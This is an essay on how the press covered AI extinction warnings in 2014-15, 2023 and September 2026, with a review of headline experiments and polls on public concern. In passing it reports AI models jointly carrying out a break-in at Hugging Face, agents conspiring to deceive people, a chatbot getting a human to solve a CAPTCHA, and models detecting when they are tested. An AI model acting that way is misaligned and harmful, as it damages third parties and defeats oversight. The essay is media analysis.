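These stories were news because of who was speaking, not because of anything an AI system had done. The speakers were a physicist, the head of a car company and a rocket company, and the former head of Microsoft. The stories quoted people who built AI mainly for an opposing view, as the BBC did with Rollo Carpenter.

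Many AI researchers signed the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015, but it was mild. The institute called for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and mentioned only "potential pitfalls". The accompanying research agenda covered unemployment, liability for driverless cars, privacy and autonomous weapons, as well as long-term control. CNET's headline, that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines", reflected only the long-term risk. Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days later, which prolonged the coverage.

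Picture editors often illustrated these stories with the robots from the "Terminator" films, and AFP compared AI to them in its text. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that the typical article came with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He thought such pictures suggested that the danger was a machine becoming conscious or wicked. He was worried about a very capable system with the wrong goals, which would need only an internet connection, not a body, to cause harm.

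Other researchers disliked the same stories because they thought the danger was remote. In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would appear in the next few hundred years. The following March Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bloomberg ran a story by Dina Bass and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, headlined "Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So".

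So the main reply in this episode was about timing. Ng also said that killer robots distracted people from what machines might do to jobs, an early version of the distraction hypothesis. But few reporters had a body of work on present harms to cite, and ProPublica's investigation of court software came out more than a year later.

The coverage came in separate bursts as individual celebrities spoke out. In July 2015 Hawking and Musk signed another open letter, this one against autonomous weapons, and newspapers printed more pictures of armed robots. The subject then faded from the general news, though in January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, still gave its mocking annual "Luddite Award" to people who warned of an AI apocalypse.

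### 2023: from a pause to extinction

By early 2023 readers could try a chatbot, which made it easier to interest them in where the technology was going. In late March newspapers reported the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed again, but so did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field. The institute again mixed near-term and long-term risks, asking whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, take over all the jobs, or replace humanity.

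The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger for about two decades, thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for Time on 29 March, he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted governments to shut down the large training runs and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Peter Doocy of Fox News drew laughter the next day when he read the prediction to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good.

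Within days, on 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors published a reply accusing the institute of ignoring harms that companies were already causing, such as worker exploitation and data theft. They were particularly annoyed that the institute had cited their own paper on language models in support of its letter. Sceptics in 2015 had mostly said that the machines were too far off, but these critics said that talk of powerful digital minds helped companies avoid blame for present harms. *Nature*'s editors took up the argument in June.

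By then coverage had moved from a proposed pause in AI development to the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the beginning of May, which gave reporters a scientist whose knowledge of the field nobody could question. The one-sentence statement on 30 May reached front pages in Britain and the United States. The BBC ran a headline saying that AI could lead to extinction, and Time soon ran a cover with the words "The End of Humanity".

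The statement suited headlines. It compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war but named no company, described no chain of events and asked for no particular law. In Entman's terms, it defined a problem without diagnosing a cause or offering much of a remedy. Its organisers had kept it short so that people who disagreed on other questions could sign it. This gave reporters a frightening conclusion and a list of signatories, but they had to find the argument elsewhere.

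Horváthová searched British newspapers for articles about AI as an existential risk from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to 30 May 2023. Of the 423 results, 196 were relevant, and these came from 33 newspapers. That is an average of about one article per newspaper per month, though the number rose over the period and peaked in May. Most of the 196 mentioned existential risk only in passing.

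She then chose five articles to represent the range and read them closely:

- a long Daily Mail feature that asked whether AI could destroy humanity
- The Independent's report on the extinction statement
- a Guardian column that called the fear silly and a form of advertising
- an article in The Times by two Oxford professors on how to contain AI
- a piece in Scotland's Herald on why Scottish politicians would need to deal with the subject

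Few of the writers wrote much about how AI would kill everyone. They usually quoted a prominent person on the danger and then turned to another subject, such as Scottish industry or competition with China. They tended to quote the same people, including Musk, Hinton and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They often grouped company executives and academics together as "experts", and only the Guardian's columnist really questioned their motives.

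Horváthová found that every source in the five articles was a man from the global north. One of the few women mentioned was included because someone had misused her picture. The articles also included few specialists from outside computer science, the AI industry and government. Gebru and Bender had published their reply two months before the extinction statement, so reporters who wanted a different view could easily have found one.

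Five articles are too few to establish how British newspapers chose their sources. A count of everyone quoted in all 196 would be much better evidence. Horváthová is also open about her left-wing politics and says she took up the subject because she had noticed the press focusing on distant apocalypses. She makes at least one factual mistake, calling Bostrom the founder of the Future of Life Institute, although she criticises reporters for not explaining the connections between such organisations. Her search ended on the day the extinction statement came out, so it covered only the beginning of the statement's coverage.

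Horváthová's larger sample doesn't suggest that extinction dominated the British press, even in an episode remembered for it. Broader fears were much more common. She cites Roe and Perkins's finding that 248 British headlines about AI in the first five months of 2023, or 37 percent of their sample, were about some impending danger. The peak lasted from the pause letter in late March to the arguments over *Nature*'s editorial in June, with a smaller revival around the Bletchley summit in November.

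### September 2026: the warning from inside

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the following evening. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives".

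Coxon's resignation might have remained a story about one unhappy employee if a senior colleague had not agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade then became a separate headline. The story was also timely for editors. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said only days earlier that AI was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase.

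Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he left. He told Mills that he went two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is decent evidence that he meant what he said, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, which stretched a term normally used for someone who exposes wrongdoing. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he worried about the shortcuts companies under pressure would take in the future. He gave a useful account of what people in the industry believed and where he thought it was heading, but he did not reveal a secret.

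The story soon spread well beyond technology desks. The celebrity site TMZ covered Coxon's interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), and told readers that they didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon himself said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from" "Terminator", a comparison researchers had spent years asking reporters to drop.

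On Saturday 12 September the heads of the companies joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. Altman and Musk agreed with him, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

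Coxon and Amodei both pointed to recent incidents, mainly the July break-in at Hugging Face, which several OpenAI models had carried out together. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that Amodei worried a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack had been public for weeks before a resignation led journalists to cover it as a story about the end of the world.

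### What the broadcasts left out

On Monday 14 September Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's "Today" with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that leading AI developers thought humanity was at risk. She asked Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic how worried people should be, and he answered, "Extremely worried." He described the attack on Hugging Face, and Guthrie then spoke of "apocalyptic outcomes". The next evening David Muir began ABC's "World News Tonight" with President Trump rejecting the "new and dire warnings". These quotations come from Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), a hostile column whose writer chose the most excited moments.

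Even so, they show how several different claims had merged into one. Coxon said that people in the industry believed AI could kill everyone by 2030. Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. Amodei's forecast, the most specific of these, was about the internet. In the passage the Associated Press quoted, he warned of an enormously expensive cyberattack that people would survive. Altman wanted to stop AI's abilities from getting ahead of the means of controlling it. A viewer who heard only "doomsday" would not have known about these differences.

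Muir also attributed the figure of more than 10 percent to "a former AI researcher", but it was Hubinger's estimate, and he still worked at Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* distinguished between the two men. The difference matters when judging the number, because a man who quit over safety and one who stayed to work on it have different reasons to sound alarmed.

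The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omits two qualifications that appear in the article. Hubinger describes the current risk as low, and he says the future danger exists without proper safeguards. Even a short headline had room for "without safeguards", which would have shown readers that Hubinger thought people could still do something about the danger.

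### The president's reply

In the earlier episodes the counter-frame came mostly from researchers, but in 2026 the loudest version came from US President Donald Trump. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he began on 13 September by blaming "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. The next day he published six posts on his network, Truth Social. *I am the hoax buster* (RTL Today, 2026), an AFP story, quotes him calling the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". He considered a strong and clever president the only guardrail AI needed.

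Trump also called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Over the speaker, Trump told an audience of technology executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traces this frame to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley, who were already describing the panic as manufactured. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation connected to the coming election and to competition from freely available AI models. Trump added his own enemies to this account and made the issue a question of loyalty to him.

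Trump's account of the companies' motives is almost the opposite of that of left-wing critics, who usually suspect that the warnings make companies richer. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Share prices fell on the Monday, because slower development would mean fewer chips and data centres. The fall counts against the view that the warnings were simply a way to attract investors, though a few days of trading can't show what the warnings will be worth to the companies in the long run.

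The reply also gave broadcasters a familiar story, the president against the heads of AI companies. Neither side of this seemingly balanced story was independent. Trump wanted the AI boom to continue and saw it as his own achievement, and the executives had products to sell. Viewers would have learned more from a computer scientist with no stake in either side, who could say which parts of the warning were supported by evidence.

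### Critics who wanted less alarm

Journalists were soon arguing about the coverage. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of extinction was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, whether or not the executives were sincere. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing among voters of both parties.

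A simpler explanation for the timing is that Coxon resigned, the post spread and his former bosses had to respond. It is hard to see how they could have planned this to protect data centres, although they may have welcomed the change of subject. Some evidence also suggests that the harms Lennard cares about stayed in the news. AFP's story on Trump's posts mentioned data centres as a major issue in the November elections, and Trump himself complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against both AI and data centres. But this is only one story, and nobody has measured whether reporting on local opposition fell that week.

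Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, thinks Trump deliberately conflated the doomsday talk with well-founded complaints about pollution, lost work and the automation of systems that were already unfair. If so, the danger is less that extinction stories displace coverage of present harms than that a politician can dismiss both at once. This possibility hardly features in earlier versions of the distraction hypothesis.

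Bode is less reliable on what the press reported. He writes that it told the public software had gained human-level awareness. None of the broadcast remarks that Fox News quoted included that claim, and Coxon spoke to Mills about models that detect when someone is testing them, which doesn't require consciousness. Bode also writes that Coxon spoke up only after making a small fortune. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, though his OpenAI equity could be worth a lot. Bode's complaint that reporters built too much on someone with four months at the company is fairer, and they could have asked Coxon about it directly.

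Ball criticised the press as badly equipped to question such people. He reported that the US senator Bernie Sanders had told the BBC's "Newsnight" that anyone who ignored the experts would have to be a "moron", and had cited Hinton's Nobel prize as part of his case. Ball objected that a prize for one kind of work doesn't make someone right about everything, and that the same deference helps optimists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also has a Nobel prize, but drug developers are unimpressed by his prediction that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Kate Devlin of King's College London told Ball that the posts by Coxon and Hubinger had received huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do".

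In his other article on the subject, Ball described extinction as a story that the AI industry had imposed. That is harder to accept for the three episodes as a whole, because in 2014 the people spreading the story were mostly outside the industry, and people inside it were telling them to calm down. Critics at the time complained that Hawking and Musk didn't work on AI. By 2026 Ball was arguing that working in the industry made someone a worse guide. Both complaints have some merit, but together they leave reporters with few acceptable sources. The obvious candidates are academics and government testers who know the systems and don't profit from them, but the broadcasts didn't lead with these people.

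A Fox News columnist attacked the networks from the right, arguing that broadcasters liked to frighten people about a dark future and gave them "Forecasts, not facts." The charge fits "Doomsday warning!" quite well. It fits the rest of Guthrie's programme less well, because the July attack and the call for a slowdown by competitors who rarely agree were both facts. The columnist did not ask for more reporting on biased software or surveillance. Lennard and Fox News both thought there was too much doom on the air, but they wanted very different coverage in its place.

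### Critics who thought the warnings deserved it

The Nation, another left-wing American magazine, published the opposite view on the same Monday that Lennard's article appeared in The Intercept. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) drew two lessons from the recent reports about AI's destructive power: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." Some people who distrusted the companies saw the warnings as a reason to regulate them, while others saw a trick to avoid regulation, so the dispute was not simply between left and right.

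Futrelle was right that the story deserved prominent coverage. If the heads of four competing car manufacturers said on the same day that their next models might be too dangerous to build at the current speed, no editor would leave the story out on the grounds that car accidents were already happening. The tone of the coverage is harder to defend. Besides pressing Coxon and Hubinger for their reasoning, reporters could have asked what the companies would do differently right away. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that coverage of the debate had left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

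The peak was brief. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that the president was still promising on 21 September that robots would not attack anyone soon. By 24 September Bode was writing about the "tail end" of the news cycle, which he thought had included Coxon appearing on Fox News to praise Trump's dealmaking. But the subject didn't disappear the way it had in late 2015. In December New Lines Magazine's *The Year AI's Dangers Stopped Being Theoretical* (2026), a podcast with Patricia Clarke, technology editor of The Observer, looked back on a "summer of AI doom".

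### Recent incidents and an older distinction

The evidence behind the warnings changed more between 2014 and 2026 than the warnings did. Hawking relied on an argument that machines might redesign themselves. In 2023 the Daily Mail feature that Horváthová studied described a chatbot that had got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep machines out. By September 2026 reporters could cite an attack on a real company, and the Associated Press described it as one of a series of hacks in which AI agents had conspired to deceive people.

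This makes the usual categories hard to apply. Guthrie's segment was about an attack that had already happened, so someone counting coverage could record it as a present harm. But she and Tyrangiel discussed the attack as a sign of what might come, so the segment was also about long-term risk. Amodei's forecast is even harder to place because it involves a loss of human control, the central long-term risk, but he thought it could happen within a year and described mostly financial damage. Many predictions about AI and jobs, which newspapers usually treat as a near-term subject, look more than a year ahead.

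Editors also found it harder in 2026 to keep the two subjects apart. In 2014, a technology desk that ignored extinction risk would have missed only some famous people's opinions. In 2026, a desk with the same policy would still have had to cover the July attack, and it would have been strange not to mention that people at the companies involved saw it as a warning.

Extinction was still a forecast, and nothing that happened in July showed that it was likely. But sceptics could no longer answer as Ng had in 2015, when he joked that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Melanie Mitchell had to explain which safeguards OpenAI's engineers had switched off.

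## Experiments on what risk headlines do to readers

In the 2023 Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI, argued that talk of extinction distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". Experiments with headlines can test only whether it distracts the public.

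### Three studies with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran by far the largest of these tests in 2024. They took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. One group saw five headlines on existential risk, another saw five on present harms, and a third saw five on AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

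The researchers changed their questions as they went along. In Study 1, on 1 February, they asked 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They called this measure *capability*, but then realised that someone could give a high score either because a harm seemed probable or because it seemed terrible.

In Study 2, on 21 May, they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separate questions about *likelihood* (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3, on 13 June, they asked another 4,800 Americans about all three. Nobody took part in more than one study.

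Researchers who keep changing a question can end up keeping whichever version gives the answer they wanted. To guard against this, Hoes and Gilardi preregistered each study, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on record in advance, and documented every change.

### What the extinction headlines changed

The table shows how much extinction headlines changed people's average ratings. A P value of 0.00 is one that rounds to zero.

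| Belief | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
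| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a big impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing.

The results for present harms are mixed. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction became more convinced that AI could cause present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, the only result in the table that supports the distraction hypothesis. But the same headlines also seemed to make people think those harms were more likely.

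Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. The likelihood question covered only ten years, which may explain part of this, since someone who fears extinction in 2050 would have had to give it a low score. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same, which is odd if they took the question literally, because the end of humanity would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps this was because the scale went no higher than "very significant", or because people struggled to judge something they didn't expect to happen. Impact looks like the least trustworthy of the three measures, and the only result in favour of distraction depends on it.

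### Why the P values are adjusted

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is below 0.05. When headlines have no effect, one test in twenty will still be significant by chance.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, three or four would still have come out significant, and the chance of at least one would have been 97 percent. Researchers therefore adjust P values upwards when they run many tests. The simplest method multiplies each P value by the number of tests, and other methods raise it less.

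The 0.42 fall had a P value of less than 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 after it. The adjusted value is just above the 0.05 threshold, but that threshold is arbitrary, and a value of 0.051 does not prove that there was no effect.

Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt. With more participants, Hoes and Gilardi estimated a *rise* of 0.11 on the same question. The plausible range for that estimate, calculated from its P value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. But Study 3 differed from Study 2, in which half the participants were British and each participant rated only one statement about present harms. The participants in Study 3 were American and rated all of the statements. A distraction effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points could still exist.

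Hoes and Gilardi sum up their results as showing no consistent evidence of distraction. Their title makes the stronger claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments support that more careful claim and are strong evidence against a large effect on readers' minds, at least immediately after reading.

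### What one sitting cannot show

Participants saw five headlines once and then answered questions, whereas news readers in September 2026 saw more than two weeks of coverage of Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and President Trump. Repetition might strengthen a small effect, or readers might stop paying attention. The experiments also can't show whether any change lasted until the next day.

The table compares people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, but an editor with one slot usually chooses between two stories. If a story about a wrongful arrest would have made readers more worried about face recognition, running an extinction story instead loses that increase, even if the extinction story lowers nobody's concern. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about present harms would better match the editor's choice. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data,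 so anyone could make that comparison.

Rating scales also don't force people to choose between risks. Someone can rate both bias and extinction eight out of ten but have time to write to a politician about only one. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 also ranked risks, but Hoes and Gilardi based their published test of distraction on the ratings. The pandemic studies of a "finite pool of worry" similarly found that people kept worrying about climate change while paying less attention to it.

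*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, points out that the experiments also could not measure competition for news space or politicians' time. The review accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### How much a warning raises fear

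Most other researchers have tested only whether warnings make people more afraid of AI. Their estimates vary greatly, and much of the variation seems to come from how they questioned participants.

The largest changes come from studies without a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, showed each of ten news articles and videos to 50 people, for a total of 500 Americans and Dutch people. According to *Paper Summary*, a post about the research by Alexia Georgiadis, the participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

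In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven recent news items. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time raised the average estimate by 11 points. Interviews on CNN and CNBC about pausing AI raised it by 9, and a Fox News article by about 4. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, but a Fox News video raised the estimate about as much as The Economist's item did, and another Time article raised it only about as much as the Fox News article. Each item had 50 participants and a different message, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of trust.

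Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds produces even larger figures. Wilson reports that after three minutes of material on catastrophic AI risks, 79 percent of respondents said they were more concerned. But someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, shows why a control matters. The group asked people for the probability that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 65 percent gave the same answer, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked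 third from last at raising people's estimates but third from first for how compelling they found it.

In an early round of these polls, with only 40 people, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The BBC's 2014 story on Hawking had a similar structure, so it may have left some readers calmer.

The argument from expert opinion, which reporters often use, did worst. One reader of the post noticed that the argument gave 5 percent as an example of an expert's estimate of the risk. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24 percent, so the experts' figure would have been reassuring for many of them. AI Impacts describes the work as "small and scrappy", so these findings are more ideas for a better study than established effects.

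### A Harvard audience and a sample of experts

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.

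Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent, while the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Sixty-one percent of them gave the same answer both times. The median could not rise by less than 20 points, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the next one above 40–60 percent was 60–80 percent.

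The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and one of them was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent to a nearly identical question, though Kestin and Soares also asked respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

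The most useful finding is that people's responses differed by how much they knew about the subject. Of the 15 people who knew only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The sample is small, but the result fits McCombs's finding about people who are unsure.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that specialists' views also barely changed. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly machine learning researchers, and got 111 responses. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy that is mainly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The fourth was a WIRED article on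 preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews, with some seeing AI as a tool and others as an agent that people might not be able to control. Field may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or roughly 22 per text, and only a large effect would show up in groups that small.

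### Pages of doom, and the wording of a sentence

The effect of risk headlines probably depends on how much people read. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested single sentences and pictures in a national American survey (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Support for developing AI was 55 percent among people who read that AI could "spell the end of humanity" and 58 percent among those who read no such sentence.

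Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans in a study by Hou, Hao and colleagues, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society and 37 for a loss of confidence in safety testing. However, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so some of the change in confidence may come from the questions.

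The data favoured no change, by seven to one, in views on whether AI would replace human workers. This is weak evidence against distraction, since a packet about doom did not make people take the threat to jobs less seriously. It is weak because the questions partly called for a forecast of whether AI would match doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. More surprisingly, the results on fear of losing control were inconclusive, although such warnings usually describe that danger.

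The study mainly tested whether it matters if writers describe AI as though it were a person. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, in versions that differed only in wording. One version of a sentence stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference, even to whether readers blamed the developer, the user or the software when something went wrong.

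This finding somewhat weakens Philip Ball's criticism of reporters who wrote that an OpenAI model had "gone rogue", but doesn't fully answer it. Hou and colleagues used general explanations, not news of a break-in, and reading such phrases for years could have an effect that reading them in one sitting doesn't.

### Which risks people would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would get Americans to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people four at a time. Each person picked the most and least compelling of the four, 15 times over, and so had to choose between messages, which a rating scale doesn't require.

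Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. Messages about inequality and mental health also did poorly, so the ranking does not simply put present harms above long-term ones. People seem to have picked what they could imagine happening to their own families. The scores are relative, so they don't show that anyone would have signed a petition.

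Trippenbach and colleagues come from advocacy and campaigning organisations and are themselves worried about extinction. They concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build public demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This reverses the distraction hypothesis by treating attention to everyday harms as the way to get action on long-term risk. They did not test whether people who are angry about chatbots' effects on children would go on to support limits on superintelligence, and a government could satisfy those people with a law on chatbots alone.

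## Opinion surveys and public attention

Headline experiments measure what people think minutes after reading. Opinion polls can show whether concern grew over years of coverage, but it is harder to tell from them why it grew.

By autumn 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had found that more US adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one on both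 themselves and society.

Pollsters can measure a trend in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words, and few have done so for long. Brookings describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, but Our World in Data (2026) could name only a few sources that show change over time.

### When people became more worried

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports answers to a question Pew has asked since 2021 about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Pew did the 2022 survey in December, just after ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 survey in the summer. Concern therefore jumped while news about AI was growing about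 sixfold and researchers were warning of extinction, but also while millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time.

The average has been steady since 2023, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 percent, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. The two groups may follow different news, but young adults may also be worried about starting their careers. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years.

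Pew's question doesn't distinguish present harms from long-term risk. The polling company YouGov has asked a more specific one, on how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) put it to 20,810 Americans on 3 April 2023, days after the first reports of the letter calling for a pause, and YouGov (2023) repeated it that November, after the Bletchley summit. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the figure for late 2024, YouGov (2025) those for 2025, and YouGov (2026) the one for the following spring:

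| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell after 2023, as one would expect if it followed the news, since the big warnings had stopped. The rise in 2025 is harder to explain this way because it came between the major news episodes. The coverage counts end in October 2024, so nobody can check whether stories about extinction also became more common in spring 2025.

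Some of the change may be noise. The later surveys had about 1,100 respondents each and margins of error of about four points. The drop from 46 to 36 percent is too large to be chance, but the rise from 37 to 43 percent is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. The question's context may also have affected the answers. In 2026 it came at the end of a long questionnaire, after a list of fifteen other harms and a question about trusting AI with deadly force.

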